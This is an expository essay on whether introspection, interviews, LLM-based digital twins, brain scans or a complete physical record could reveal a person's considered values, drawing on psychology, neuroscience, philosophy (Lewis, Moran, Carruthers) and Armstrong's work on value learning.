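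Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people also reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. It is easier to say "that isn't what I chose" to someone who has already made mistakes.

The 13% figure from 2005 therefore probably understates how much people notice. But in the new experiment, people guessed which photograph had scored higher in a competition, so we can learn little from it about convictions. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why people's policy opinions were still shifted a week later, unless they felt bound by what they had told the experimenter. At least some people seem to have adopted a view because someone showed it to them as their own.

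### People often know what they weigh

Evidence from one common kind of decision, choosing between options that differ in several respects, counts against Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism. For *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then to report how much weight they had given each. If someone nearly always chooses the quieter home unless the other is far bigger, researchers can use a statistical model to infer that noise matters a lot to her and size a little. The team compared the weights that best fitted each person's choices with the weights that person reported.

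In two studies of homes, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average. In a study of films, where participants had to watch a trailer for one of their choices, the average correlation was 0.57. Some people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44, and the senior academics among them guessed lowest, at 0.32.

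Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, but for homes their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films five times as much.

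People were less accurate at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the shortcuts they had used, such as looking only at the most important attribute, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had, so asking people how well they know themselves doesn't show whose reports are reliable.

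People may be good at reporting the considerations they weigh but poor at detecting influences they wouldn't count as considerations, which would reconcile these findings with the stockings study. Size and traffic were on the screen, most people would call both good reasons for choosing a home, and participants knew they should watch how they chose. Nobody thinks being on the right is a reason to buy stockings. Similarly, Mara could accurately report that she thought about the overtime pay and her manager's mood, but miss that her manager always asks when she is tired. Even a perfect report of her weights would not settle her considered values, because she might know exactly how much her fear of her manager affects her decision and wish it had no effect.

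### What is a report evidence of?

Philosophers disagree about how people come to know their own minds, which affects how an observer should collect reports. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental system they use to interpret others. On his view, Mara has more evidence about herself than anyone else has, including her silent speech, mental images and feelings, but she never observes her values directly. This theory predicts choice blindness, because people given false evidence about their choices would interpret that evidence. The choosers' advantage over observers doesn't refute the theory, because choosers could also draw on what they had felt and said to themselves.

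If Carruthers is right, Mara is well placed to report her own values but can be mistaken about them. An observer should compare her account with those of people who know her, and ask her what went through her mind on Friday as well as what she values. Her certainty would be weak evidence that she is right, because she would be interpreting herself so quickly that it feels like direct observation.

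Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks this leaves out the most important way in which people know their own attitudes. If you ask someone whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief. Likewise, Mara can answer "Do you value time with your family?" by considering whether that time is worth valuing. If she concludes that it is, her conclusion helps make it true that she values it. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts her therapist's evidence that she resents her brother, though she sees no reason to resent him. She knows about her resentment much as she might know about somebody else's.

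On Moran's view, the wording of a question can change the kind of answer it gets. "What do you usually put first?" prompts Mara to predict her behaviour, whereas "What is worth putting first?" prompts her to make up her mind, which is closer to what considered values require. But an interview that helps her decide also changes what the next interview will measure. A different answer two weeks later could show that she has thought about it, but researchers measuring retest consistency would count it as noise. The weakness of this approach is that her decision may not affect what she does. Mara might sincerely conclude that her family matters most and still be back at her desk on Saturday. Watson would want to see that conclusion incline her to stay home at least sometimes.

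John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, proposed in 2024 that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs as they would any others, using feelings of reward as evidence. A graduate who expects to love banking but feels flat every day for a year learns she was wrong about what she values. She can also discount misleading evidence, such as the pleasure a drug produces.

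An observer can therefore treat Mara's report only as an estimate, and it helps to ask how sure she is and what experience would change her mind. A month of free weekends might teach Mara and the observer more than a dozen questionnaires would. But the account needs an explanation of what her beliefs are about. In a later essay, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, because readers can be right or wrong about him even though he doesn't exist. Chater used Anna Karenina to make almost the opposite point. When Mara treats one pleasure as evidence of her values and another as a drug effect, she relies on a normative assumption that doesn't come from the pleasures themselves.

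### The true self other people see

If Mara is an unreliable witness to her own values, her friends may not be a reliable check. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that people's views about someone's "true self" depend on their own values. In one of their stories, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and teaches others to resist attraction to their own sex, but is attracted to men himself. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. Participants also read about people who changed for better or worse. When a neglectful father became a devoted one, they tended to say that his true self had emerged, but they were less inclined to say so when a devoted father became neglectful.

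Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that people generally believe the true self is morally good, both in themselves and in others. They doubt that the true self is something science could discover. People who believe their true self is good may credit themselves with whichever values they approve of, so this bias can affect what Mara reports about her values as well as what her friends report about them.

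An observer trying to identify Mara's considered values could easily mistake their own values for hers. A friend devoted to his own children would say that the real Mara wants to be at home, while an ambitious colleague might say that she wants to be at the office. Relatives guessing what an unconscious patient would want could make the same mistake. One precaution is to ask people with opposite values to judge the same evidence. If each concludes that Mara secretly agrees with them, their judgements are weak evidence of what she values.

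### Building a model of a person from what they say

Language models offer another way to use self-reports. Park and colleagues, for example, used them to simulate people they had interviewed. The first version, released in 2024, combined GPT-4o with the interviews and a system for storing reflections on them, according to *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026). Researchers now often call such a model a digital twin.

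In the revised study, which used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 for most of its simulations, Park and colleagues included comparisons that show how much each kind of self-report adds:

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
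| The person's replies to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey replies | 72.8% |
| Both, using a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best untrained simulation has a corrected score of about 0.92, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75 by the same method. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own retest the model closes. The gap is 20.2 percentage points, and the model closes 13.5 of them, or two thirds. The paragraph people wrote about themselves closed almost none of it, so a short self-description seems to be a poor substitute for a long conversation.

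A model can be accurate on average without being able to tell people apart. Suppose nearly everyone rates family at 4 or 5 out of 5. A model that answers 4.5 for everybody will rarely be far off, but it can't distinguish one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to population averages even when given a person's own writing. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. In one test from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their digital twins had almost identical average scores, at 3.58 and 3.57 on one scale, but the twins differed less from one another than the people did.

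Researchers therefore need more than one score. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses retest data from 2,058 Americans on 17 tasks. Its measures include whether the twins differ from each other on a question the way the people do, and whether a twin reproduces one person's pattern of answers across many questions. A model could do well on the second measure just by giving typical answers, since nearly everyone ranks benevolence above power.

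Simulated replies convince strangers more easily than people who know the person being simulated. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers picked some simulated replies at least as often as the real person's, but seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often. Both groups are tiny, though the difference is what one would expect if the models sounded human but not like anyone in particular.

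In Park and colleagues' economic games, interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions, and the models chose what would earn the most money more often than real people did. A twin built from an interview with Mara would probably reproduce her statement that family comes first, but it might still mispredict which Saturdays she would work for double pay.

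## What have brain recordings shown about what people value?

Interviews, and the digital twins built from them, depend on what a person says. A brain scanner can record her reaction to something before she says anything about it, so it might pick up preferences she can't or won't report. Neuroscientists have found brain activity that rises with how much people like things, and they can use it to predict simple choices somewhat better than chance.

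### How researchers find a value signal

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there, and the scanner detects the change over the next few seconds. It measures this change in tens of thousands of voxels, cubes about 3 millimetres wide that each contain a huge number of neurons.

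Someone in the scanner might look at pictures of snacks and rate each one or bid money for it. Researchers then look for voxels whose activity rises with her ratings or bids. If a voxel responds a little to a snack she would pay up to 50 cents for, more to a $2 snack, and still more to a $4 one, researchers say it carries a value signal.

*Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) reviews many studies that found such signals in the same few brain areas. The main ones are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, deep inside the brain. Both respond to food, money, consumer goods and other rewards. Many neuroscientists conclude that the brain has a "common currency", a single scale of value that would let a person compare things that have nothing else in common, as prices let a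 shopper compare a book with a lunch.

### Predicting which snack people will choose

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether brain activity recorded while people were not making choices could predict their later choices. They recruited 35 people but excluded eight who moved their heads too much. The remaining 27 arrived hungry and looked at pictures of 100 snacks in a scanner, three times each. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack, but not that they would be choosing between them. After leaving the scanner, they chose between pairs of the snacks and then rated every snack from −3 to 3.

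The researchers built a separate model for each person. Each model used the same formula for noisy choices as inverse reinforcement learning, but replaced the difference in value between two options with differences in the brain's response to them. With about 45,000 voxels and only 50 choices, some voxels will match a person's choices by chance, so the researchers fitted each model to 48 choices, predicted the remaining two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

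For the first ten people, accuracy was well above 80%, which the researchers thought too good to be true. They had shown these people 200 random pairs, so the same snack kept turning up. Some voxels will by chance respond to one snack and no other. The model could use them to identify the snack and predict that a person who had picked it before would pick it again, without detecting how much she liked it. The researchers showed each snack to the other 17 people in only one pair, and accuracy fell:

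| What the model predicted | People | Accuracy (guessing would give 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's choices | 17 | 61.3% |
| The same, for people whose models clearly beat guessing | 9 | 68.2% |
| The same, for everyone else | 8 | 53.5% |
| Whether a group's average rating of a snack was above the median | 27 | 73% |
| The same, using a model fitted to other people | 13 at a time | 60.3% |

The 68% figure makes the method look more accurate than it was because it leaves out the people for whom the method failed. If the true accuracy was 61.3% for everybody, luck alone would put the better half of the group at about 67% and the worse half at about 56%, since there were only 50 predictions per person. There is some evidence that the nine really were different. When their models gave a choice a probability 10 percentage points higher, the prediction was right about 8 points more often,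 whereas for the other eight the model's probability was unrelated to accuracy. Smith and colleagues couldn't explain this, as they detected no difference between the two groups in attentiveness, strength of preference or head movement.

People's own ratings agreed with their choices 85% to 90% of the time. The comparison with the scans favors the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit. Choosing something can also change how much a person likes it. The gap is still large, and Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans added anything to what people could have told them.

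### Why the predictions are weak

An earlier study, *Choice from Non-Choice* (Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2011), measured activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex while people looked at 20 items, including CDs, DVDs and lotteries. Afterwards people chose between every pair of items, twice. In 56% of choices, they picked the item that had produced more activity, rising to 83% for the items furthest apart in the ranking by activity. They were much more consistent with their own choices, changing their minds on only 9% of the pairs.

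Some of the same researchers later estimated, in *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019), that measurement error accounted for more than 95% of the random variation in their model. This explains how a value signal can be well established and still predict choices poorly. Researchers can show that activity rises with value by averaging over many trials and people, which cancels out much of the noise. But to predict whether one person will choose a CD or a DVD, they have to rely on a few noisy measurements of each.

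Webb and colleagues also compared the scans with each item's price and Amazon star rating. These predicted about 65% of choices, against about 58% to 60% for brain activity. Using both raised accuracy to about 70%, so the scans contained information about these particular people that the price and rating did not. All these figures are for choices that the researchers had also used to fit the models, so predictions of new choices might be less accurate. Using a different method, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) got a similar result for food packaging in *Appearance Matters*, predicting which of two packages people would choose with at most 61.2% accuracy.

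### Forecasting what crowds will like

Averaging over people removes some noise, which is why Smith and colleagues predicted a group's ratings better than one person's choices. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroforecasting*, reports a study by Alexander Genevsky, Lester Tong and Brian Knutson that used small groups to forecast the behaviour of much larger ones. The researchers scanned 32 people deciding whether to fund crowdfunding projects and 33 deciding whether to keep watching short videos. Nearly 3,000 people online then judged the same projects, and about 1,000 judged the videos.

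Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted which projects and videos would be popular online, even when the people scanned differed from the online audience in age and other respects. The scanned people's choices and ratings predicted popularity well only when the two groups were similar. Scans of 20 to 25 people were enough for a reliable prediction.

Genevsky and colleagues think these forecasts work because people share their first emotional reactions. Later in a decision, people bring in their own memories and circumstances, and the medial prefrontal cortex becomes more important. Activity there varied more from person to person and did not consistently forecast what the crowd would like. An observer trying to find out what Mara values needs to detect what differs between her and other people, so the success of these forecasts is weak evidence of how well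 a scanner could do with her.

### Value, salience and confidence

Brain activity that rises with value may also rise with importance, or salience. A person pays more attention to a $100 prize than to a $1 prize, so a region that tracks salience would look as though it tracked value. To separate the two, researchers need to include bad outcomes, because losing $100 is more salient than losing $1 but worth less.

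Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, showed 18 people signals that they might win money, lose money, see a pleasant face or get an electric shock on the ankle. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how pleasant people found the signal, with no clear effect of salience, which is how strongly the signal drew their attention. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with both pleasantness and salience, so a strong response there could mean that someone wants a thing or dreads it. This leaves some doubt about whether the crowd forecasts measured value, since a video can hold people's attention without their valuing it.

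In 2015 Maël Lebreton and colleagues reported that the prefrontal signal rises with people's confidence in a rating as well as with the rating itself. People tend to be surest about what they strongly like or dislike, so confidence, like salience, is highest at both ends of the scale. Zhang and colleagues may have missed a weak effect of this kind because they had only 18 participants. If Lebreton and colleagues are right, a mild preference that Mara is sure of could produce as much activity as a strong one that she doubts. An observer couldn't separate the strength of her preference from her confidence in it using the level of this signal alone.

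### Is there a common currency?

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that no single scale of value underlies people's choices. In their main example, a university must appoint one of two lecturers. One has the higher citation score (62 against 40), and the other has the higher teaching rating (7 out of 10 against 4). The committee can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown deny that there is any further quantity, such as "academic quality", that would determine how many citations make up for one point of teaching.

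If they are right, people have to rely on rankings, and rankings can be impossible to combine consistently. Suppose that Mara compares three jobs:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Hours | B | C | A |
| Interest | C | A | B |

Imagine someone comparing three jobs on pay, interest and hours. Job A beats B on pay and interest, B beats C on pay and hours, and C beats A on hours and interest. If she always takes the job that wins on more counts, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Walasek and Brown think this is why preference reversals and similar inconsistencies are so common. On their view, people who reverse their preferences have no hidden scale of value to misread.

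However, people do seem to make trade-offs. In Morris and colleagues' study of housing choices, a weighted sum of features such as size and traffic described people's decisions well. Walasek and Brown, whose theory allows trade-offs within a single value, can reply that these features all bear on one value, how good a home is to live in. This reply makes their theory harder to test, since a critic could also say that teaching and research bear on one value.

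Some neuroscientists believe the brain values different rewards on a single scale, or "common currency". The same regions respond to very different rewards, but this isn't enough to show a common scale, because one voxel contains so many neurons that separate groups of them could be responding to food and to money. Some studies have found better evidence, in which a model trained on brain responses to one kind of reward can predict how people value another. But when experimenters ask for a dollar bid on every item, they require people to put everything on one scale. The brain activity may reflect the effort to answer, and people might not have put the items on any scale if nobody had asked.

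Even when the brain uses a shared signal for the value of different things, the same signal strength may not always mean the same value. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, scanned 14 people on three days each while they chose between money and either a single item or a bundle of two. People valued bundles at less than the sum of their parts. By the researchers' formula, two items worth $4 each to someone were worth about $6.70 together. Models trained on brain responses to single items could predict the values of bundles from activity in several prefrontal regions, which supports a shared signal. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fitted an option's value relative to others of its kind better than its value in dollars. A $4 item could therefore produce a different response from a $4 bundle, because $4 is fairly high for a single item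 but fairly low for a bundle. Single items and bundles appeared in random order, so the brain must have readjusted within seconds.

If a scan showed that Mara's brain responded more to a picture of her office than to one of her kitchen, an observer trying to weigh her values would need to know what else she had been comparing each of them with.

The brain's response to an option can also depend on what the person is trying to do. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) describes experiments in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed either the taste of foods or their healthiness, depending on which the experimenters had told people to think about. It also reviews studies of people with damage to this region. These patients could still judge the value of complicated things reliably, but they based their judgements on different features than other people did. When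 choosing between political candidates, they gave less weight than others to how competent a candidate looked, and about the same weight to attractiveness. Vaidya and Fellows conclude that the region helps to put a value together from its parts, which fits the constructed view of preferences better than the idea of a stored list.

### Political and basic values

Some researchers have looked for values in the brain's structure instead of its activity, since structure is more stable. In 2011 Ryota Kanai and colleagues scanned 90 young adults in London. Those who described themselves as more liberal tended to have more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to conflicting information. More conservative participants tended to have a larger right amygdala, which is active in fear and other emotions.

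In 2024 Diamantis Petropoulos Petalas, Gijs Schumacher and Steven Scholte published a replication with 928 people in the Netherlands. They had preregistered their analysis, committing to it in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever one gave the best result. They found no link between ideology and the anterior cingulate cortex. They did find a link between conservatism and the amygdala, but it was about a third as strong as in London, far too weak to reveal one person's politics. The link also doesn't show that the amygdala makes people conservative, because experience can change the brain.

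Small studies often exaggerate links between brain measures and psychological traits. Using scans of about 50,000 people, Scott Marek and colleagues showed in 2022 that most of these links are so weak that researchers need thousands of participants to find them reliably. Research on Schwartz's basic values has used far fewer. In a 2016 study, Zacharopoulos and colleagues compared the ten values with the sizes of 14 brain structures in 87 people, and found that those who cared more about hedonism had a larger left globus pallidus, a structure involved in movement and reward. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but the finding still needs to be replicated in a much larger sample.

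Brosch and Sander tried to find basic values in brain activity. People rated how important things like "correcting injustice" or "respecting traditions" were to them, and how much they liked activities such as eating an apple or playing tennis. The questions about activities activated the brain regions usually associated with value. The questions about basic values produced more activity in the dorsal striatum and in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that is also active when people think about themselves. The experiment may therefore have detected self-reflection, which the questions invite, rather than the values themselves. Brosch and Sander knew of no other study linking basic values to that prefrontal region, and called for a replication.

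Studies of giving are more closely tied to what people do. In experiments that Brosch and Sander review, the striatum responded both when people received money and when they gave it to charity. It responded more strongly to voluntary gifts than to compulsory, tax-like ones. People whose striatum responded more to money for themselves chose to give less often. This is some evidence that the value regions play a part in moral choices as well as choices between snacks, though the sums were small and people decided on the spot.

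Reading moral values from the brain is harder than detecting what someone is thinking about. In 2023 Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing. Different kinds of wrong, such as cruelty and disloyalty, produced different patterns of activity, and responses also varied with people's politics. A pattern like this can show that Mara is considering a case of disloyalty, but not how much loyalty she would give up for something else or whether she would still accept that trade-off after a week's thought.

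### From the scanner to ordinary life

Even for food, people's responses in a scanner don't fully predict what they do later. *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment* describes a study in which 23 lean and 40 overweight people judged pictures of food in a scanner and then ate from a buffet. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted what they ate to some extent, and the two groups' brains responded similarly to the taste and healthiness of the foods. But overweight participants ate a larger proportion of unhealthy food at the buffet, and neither their choices in the scanner nor their brain activity predicted this.

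The buffet might show what these people really wanted, or the scans might show what they valued before they were tempted. As with Mara's Monday plans and Friday choices, we would need a normative assumption to choose between these interpretations, even with more scans.

Most of this research has measured how much people like snacks, goods and small sums of money at the moment they see them. Mara's commitment to her family includes plans for years ahead, promises she has made, and a readiness to do things she won't enjoy. She might feel little when she sees a picture of her daughter's school and still arrange her working life around it. Researchers also have no good way to check whether a scan has detected such a commitment. They can check a prediction about snacks by waiting a few minutes to see what the person chooses. To check a prediction about Mara's considered values, they would need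 to know what she would stand by after careful thought, which is what they hoped to learn from the scan.

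## Would complete knowledge of a brain settle what its owner values?

A scanner blurs huge numbers of neurons together. Suppose instead that an observer had a perfect record of Mara's brain and body, down to the last particle, and unlimited time to study it. The observer could predict what she would do and say as well as anyone ever could, but would need something more to work out what she values. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to say what that is.

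### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and how all these depend on one another. The interpreter has to use these facts, which are stated without reference to beliefs or desires, to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean.

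Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how physical facts could determine mental ones, not to propose a research method. He assumed that two physically identical people could not differ in their beliefs or desires. On that assumption, if the physical facts don't settle what Karl believes or wants, no further fact does.

The interpreter can't simply read desires off movements, because beliefs and desires trade off against each other. Say Karl raises his arm at the kerb. He may want a taxi and believe that a raised arm stops one, or he may want to be left alone and believe that a raised arm drives taxis away. Either pair explains the movement. Lewis therefore added six principles, which he took from common sense about how people work:

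| Principle | What it requires | A reading it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl mostly believes and wants what we would in his place | He raises his arm to repel taxis |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | His movements have nothing to do with what he wants |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of each other | "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, though people shout it at trees |
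| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences | Every sentence has its own arbitrary meaning |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | He would never voice most of his beliefs, though he has no reason for secrecy |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same in his language and in ours | He believes something in our words and doubts it in his own |

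The principle of charity matters most for values. In its crudest version, the interpreter attributes their own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other principles allow. Lewis preferred a version that takes account of Karl's history. It assumes that Karl and the interpreter have roughly the same basic values and learn from evidence in roughly the same way, so most differences in what they want come from different experiences. The assumption is only rough because training can change basic values too; Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

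One objection is that this lets interpreters read their own values into Karl. Lewis admitted that they would be going by their own opinion, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply about whether Karl would rather be warm than freezing, but it is less reassuring about Mara, since liberals and conservatives reading the same story about a man's "true self" found different values in it. An interpreter who cares most about his work and one who cares most about his children could disagree about what Mara values wherever the other principles didn't settle the question.

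Still, Lewis's version of charity is useful for finding considered values, because it separates a person's basic values from the desires that depend on beliefs. An interpreter who had separated them could correct the beliefs and work out what the person would want with good information. If Mara works weekends only because she wrongly thinks no insurer will pay for her child's treatment, the interpreter could tell that she would stop once she learned the truth.

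### What Lewis left open

Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several imperfect ones do about equally well. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about Karl's beliefs and desires. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and he had ruled out in advance any proof against it. W. V. Quine had argued for a much more thorough indeterminacy. His thesis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, is that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

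Mara may be more like the thief than like someone with a perfect interpretation. Rationalization favours reading her calendar as a sign that she prefers work, while Manifestation favours taking her at her word that family comes first. Lewis granted that this kind of conflict can leave a person's desires indeterminate and then set such cases aside, but people like Mara most need help working out what they value.

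In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that an interpreter should consider other people as well as Karl. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain state of its hardware stores the number 6099241494 because of what that state does in calculators of the same model. Lewis would say that the state stores this number even in a calculator with a manufacturing fault that makes the state do something else. Likewise, a brain state is a desire for fame if the best scheme for interpreting people in general treats it as one, even if it has odd effects in Karl.

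By this standard, a complete record of Mara's brain would not be enough, because the observer would also need her history and a lot of information about other people. Comparing her with others could work in her favour, because a state that amounts to love of family in most people would count as love of family in her, even if fear of her manager kept it from affecting her weekends. But the comparison requires brains that are alike in the relevant ways. Lewis conceded that people might differ so much that Karl could not be compared with anyone. This is a serious worry if Alex Turner is right that each person stores learned ideas in different cells.

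Lewis considered Karl's attitudes indeterminate wherever the schemes that tie for best disagree about them. One can then credit Karl only with the attitudes that all these schemes assign or, more boldly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. A cautious helper would choose the first option, treating it as settled that Mara cares about both her family and her work but leaving open which she values more.

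### Three boxes without labels

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any values can fit any behaviour applies to an observer who sees only what a person does. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong asked how much seeing inside the agent would help, and distinguished three levels of access. With black-box access, the observer can see what the agent does in any situation. White-box access adds the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box access also adds correct labels for the parts of that mechanism, such as "beliefs" and "preferences". One reader compared the three levels to being able to run a program, having its source code with every name replaced by a random string, and having the source code with well-chosen names.

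Even a complete record of a person's behaviour would not determine the mechanism behind it, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest one often works well, but a perfect brain scan would remove the need to choose by showing the mechanism directly. Armstrong argues that an observer would still have to decide which parts of the mechanism to label as values, and that choosing the simplest labelling would not help.

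His diagram has three boxes. Arrows run from what the agent observes into Box 1 and Box 2, and from both of these into Box 3, which produces the action. At least three sets of labels fit:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | Beliefs | Preferences | Action selector |
| Swapped labels | Preferences | Beliefs | Action selector |
| Redrawn boxes | Shrinks to a wire called "beliefs" | Shrinks to a wire called "preferences" | Action selector, now containing almost everything |

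Suppose most people would call a pattern in Mara's Box 1 a belief that her manager will be annoyed if she refuses. Under the swapped labels, the same pattern is a desire for her manager to be annoyed. The arrows don't change, so the wiring doesn't rule out this reading.

The third set of labels changes where the boxes end, so that Boxes 1 and 2 only pass information along and Box 3 does all the processing. Under these labels, Mara has no real preferences and acts by rote, which is nearly the same as one of the absurdly simple accounts of her behaviour from the earlier theorem. This set is also simpler than the ordinary one, because it doesn't have to specify the boundaries between the three parts. An observer who prefers simple labels will therefore tend to choose it.

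Armstrong agrees that labels need reasons, since without them we could call a box "Tuna". He calls these reasons structural assumptions, and one is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. The observer could measure how much each new observation alters each box and label the steadier one "preferences", which would exclude the swap. This assumption has exceptions, since Mara has believed for thirty years that Paris is in France, and a craving can come and go in an afternoon. Armstrong would add other assumptions, for example that sudden changes in preference accompany personal crises, that a red face and shouting indicate anger, or that a particular behaviour shows a bias. With enough assumptions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference will fit them all.

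Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind, and they exclude several of the absurd readings. Rationalization excludes the reading on which Mara acts by rote, because she would then have no reasons for what she did. Charity counts against the reading on which she wants whatever she does, since few interpreters would want that in her place. Lewis thought such principles were part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", so anyone who ignored them would be talking about something else. Armstrong treats them as information that someone has to give a machine. In practice the machine needs much the same list of assumptions either way, and common sense offers no agreed answer on whether Mara's fear on a Friday is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it.

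### Networks that researchers can read completely

Nobody has a complete record of a human brain, but researchers have complete records of artificial neural networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by separately detecting "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers found that several incompatible algorithms passed strict causal tests as explanations of the same network, and that each algorithm could be located in several places in it.

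A brain might be easier to interpret in one respect, since an explanation would have to fit an enormous range of behaviour. But a brain also has far more parts in which to find a pattern. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on the insides of neural networks, warns that it is hard to distinguish real explanations from stories that people impose. Single units in these networks often respond to several unrelated things. If neurons in Mara's brain do the same, the cells that carry her beliefs may also carry her preferences, in which case picking out a group of cells would not separate the two.

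Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers can inspect every number in some of them, but that access hasn't settled whether it is legitimate to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to them at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about this across several disciplines. The comparison with Mara is imperfect, because nobody doubts that she has some desires.

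### Are preferences only in the eye of the onlooker?

One of Armstrong's readers thought the three boxes assumed too much. Perhaps no part of the mechanism corresponds to preferences, and preferences are instead a summary that observers calculate from many parts, just as an engineer can calculate a car's centre of gravity from its parts even though it isn't a part that a mechanic could remove.

Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way people interpret robots and each other. He replied that the summary is then a labelled model in the onlookers' heads, so someone still has to choose it. Engineers agree on the formula for a centre of gravity. Onlookers would need to agree on a similar formula for preferences, and the dispute about labels would become a dispute about which formula to use.

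Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think that having certain beliefs and desires simply means acting in ways that an onlooker could predict well enough by assuming that you are rational and have them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes this view from Goldstein and Lederman. It rules out the theory that Mara does the worst thing she can at every moment, because someone who did that would not be rational. It doesn't rule out the theory that she wants precisely whatever she does, which predicts her behaviour perfectly, so interpretationists also need something like Lewis's charity. They have trouble explaining mistakes too, because the more rational they assume Mara to be, the harder it is for them to say that she worked forty weekends against her own values.

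### Would a good learner find the division anyway?

Another reader argued that any competent learner would discover preferences because they make prediction easier. For example, when hockey teams switch ends for the second period, someone who has described each team's aim separately from its skills and tactics only has to change which goal the team is attacking. Without that separation, they would have to describe every player's movements again. De Font-Reaulx similarly believes that human values have a rational structure that a machine could use to predict them.

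Armstrong replied that dividing an agent in the way that most simplifies its description may not separate its preferences from everything else. People find the usual division easy because they already have a theory of mind, a working understanding of what others think and want. A learner without one might or might not divide an agent differently, and Armstrong said researchers should find out by experiment.

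The hockey example makes it likely that a good learner would discover something like goals, but it is less convincing about mistakes. A learner predicting Mara's weekends would probably discover a component that gives great weight to whatever comes soonest, since this explains why she abandons her Monday plans on Fridays. The learner would predict equally well whether it labelled this component a preference or a bias, but a helper would have to treat Mara differently in each case.

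### The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Armstrong describes two scenarios. In the optimistic one, people give an algorithm a few labelled examples and general hints, such as that a random number's effect on a price is a bias, or that people are at least weakly rational. The algorithm then sorts everything else into preferences, beliefs and biases much as people would. He thinks that if one of these categories is easy to deduce, the others are too.

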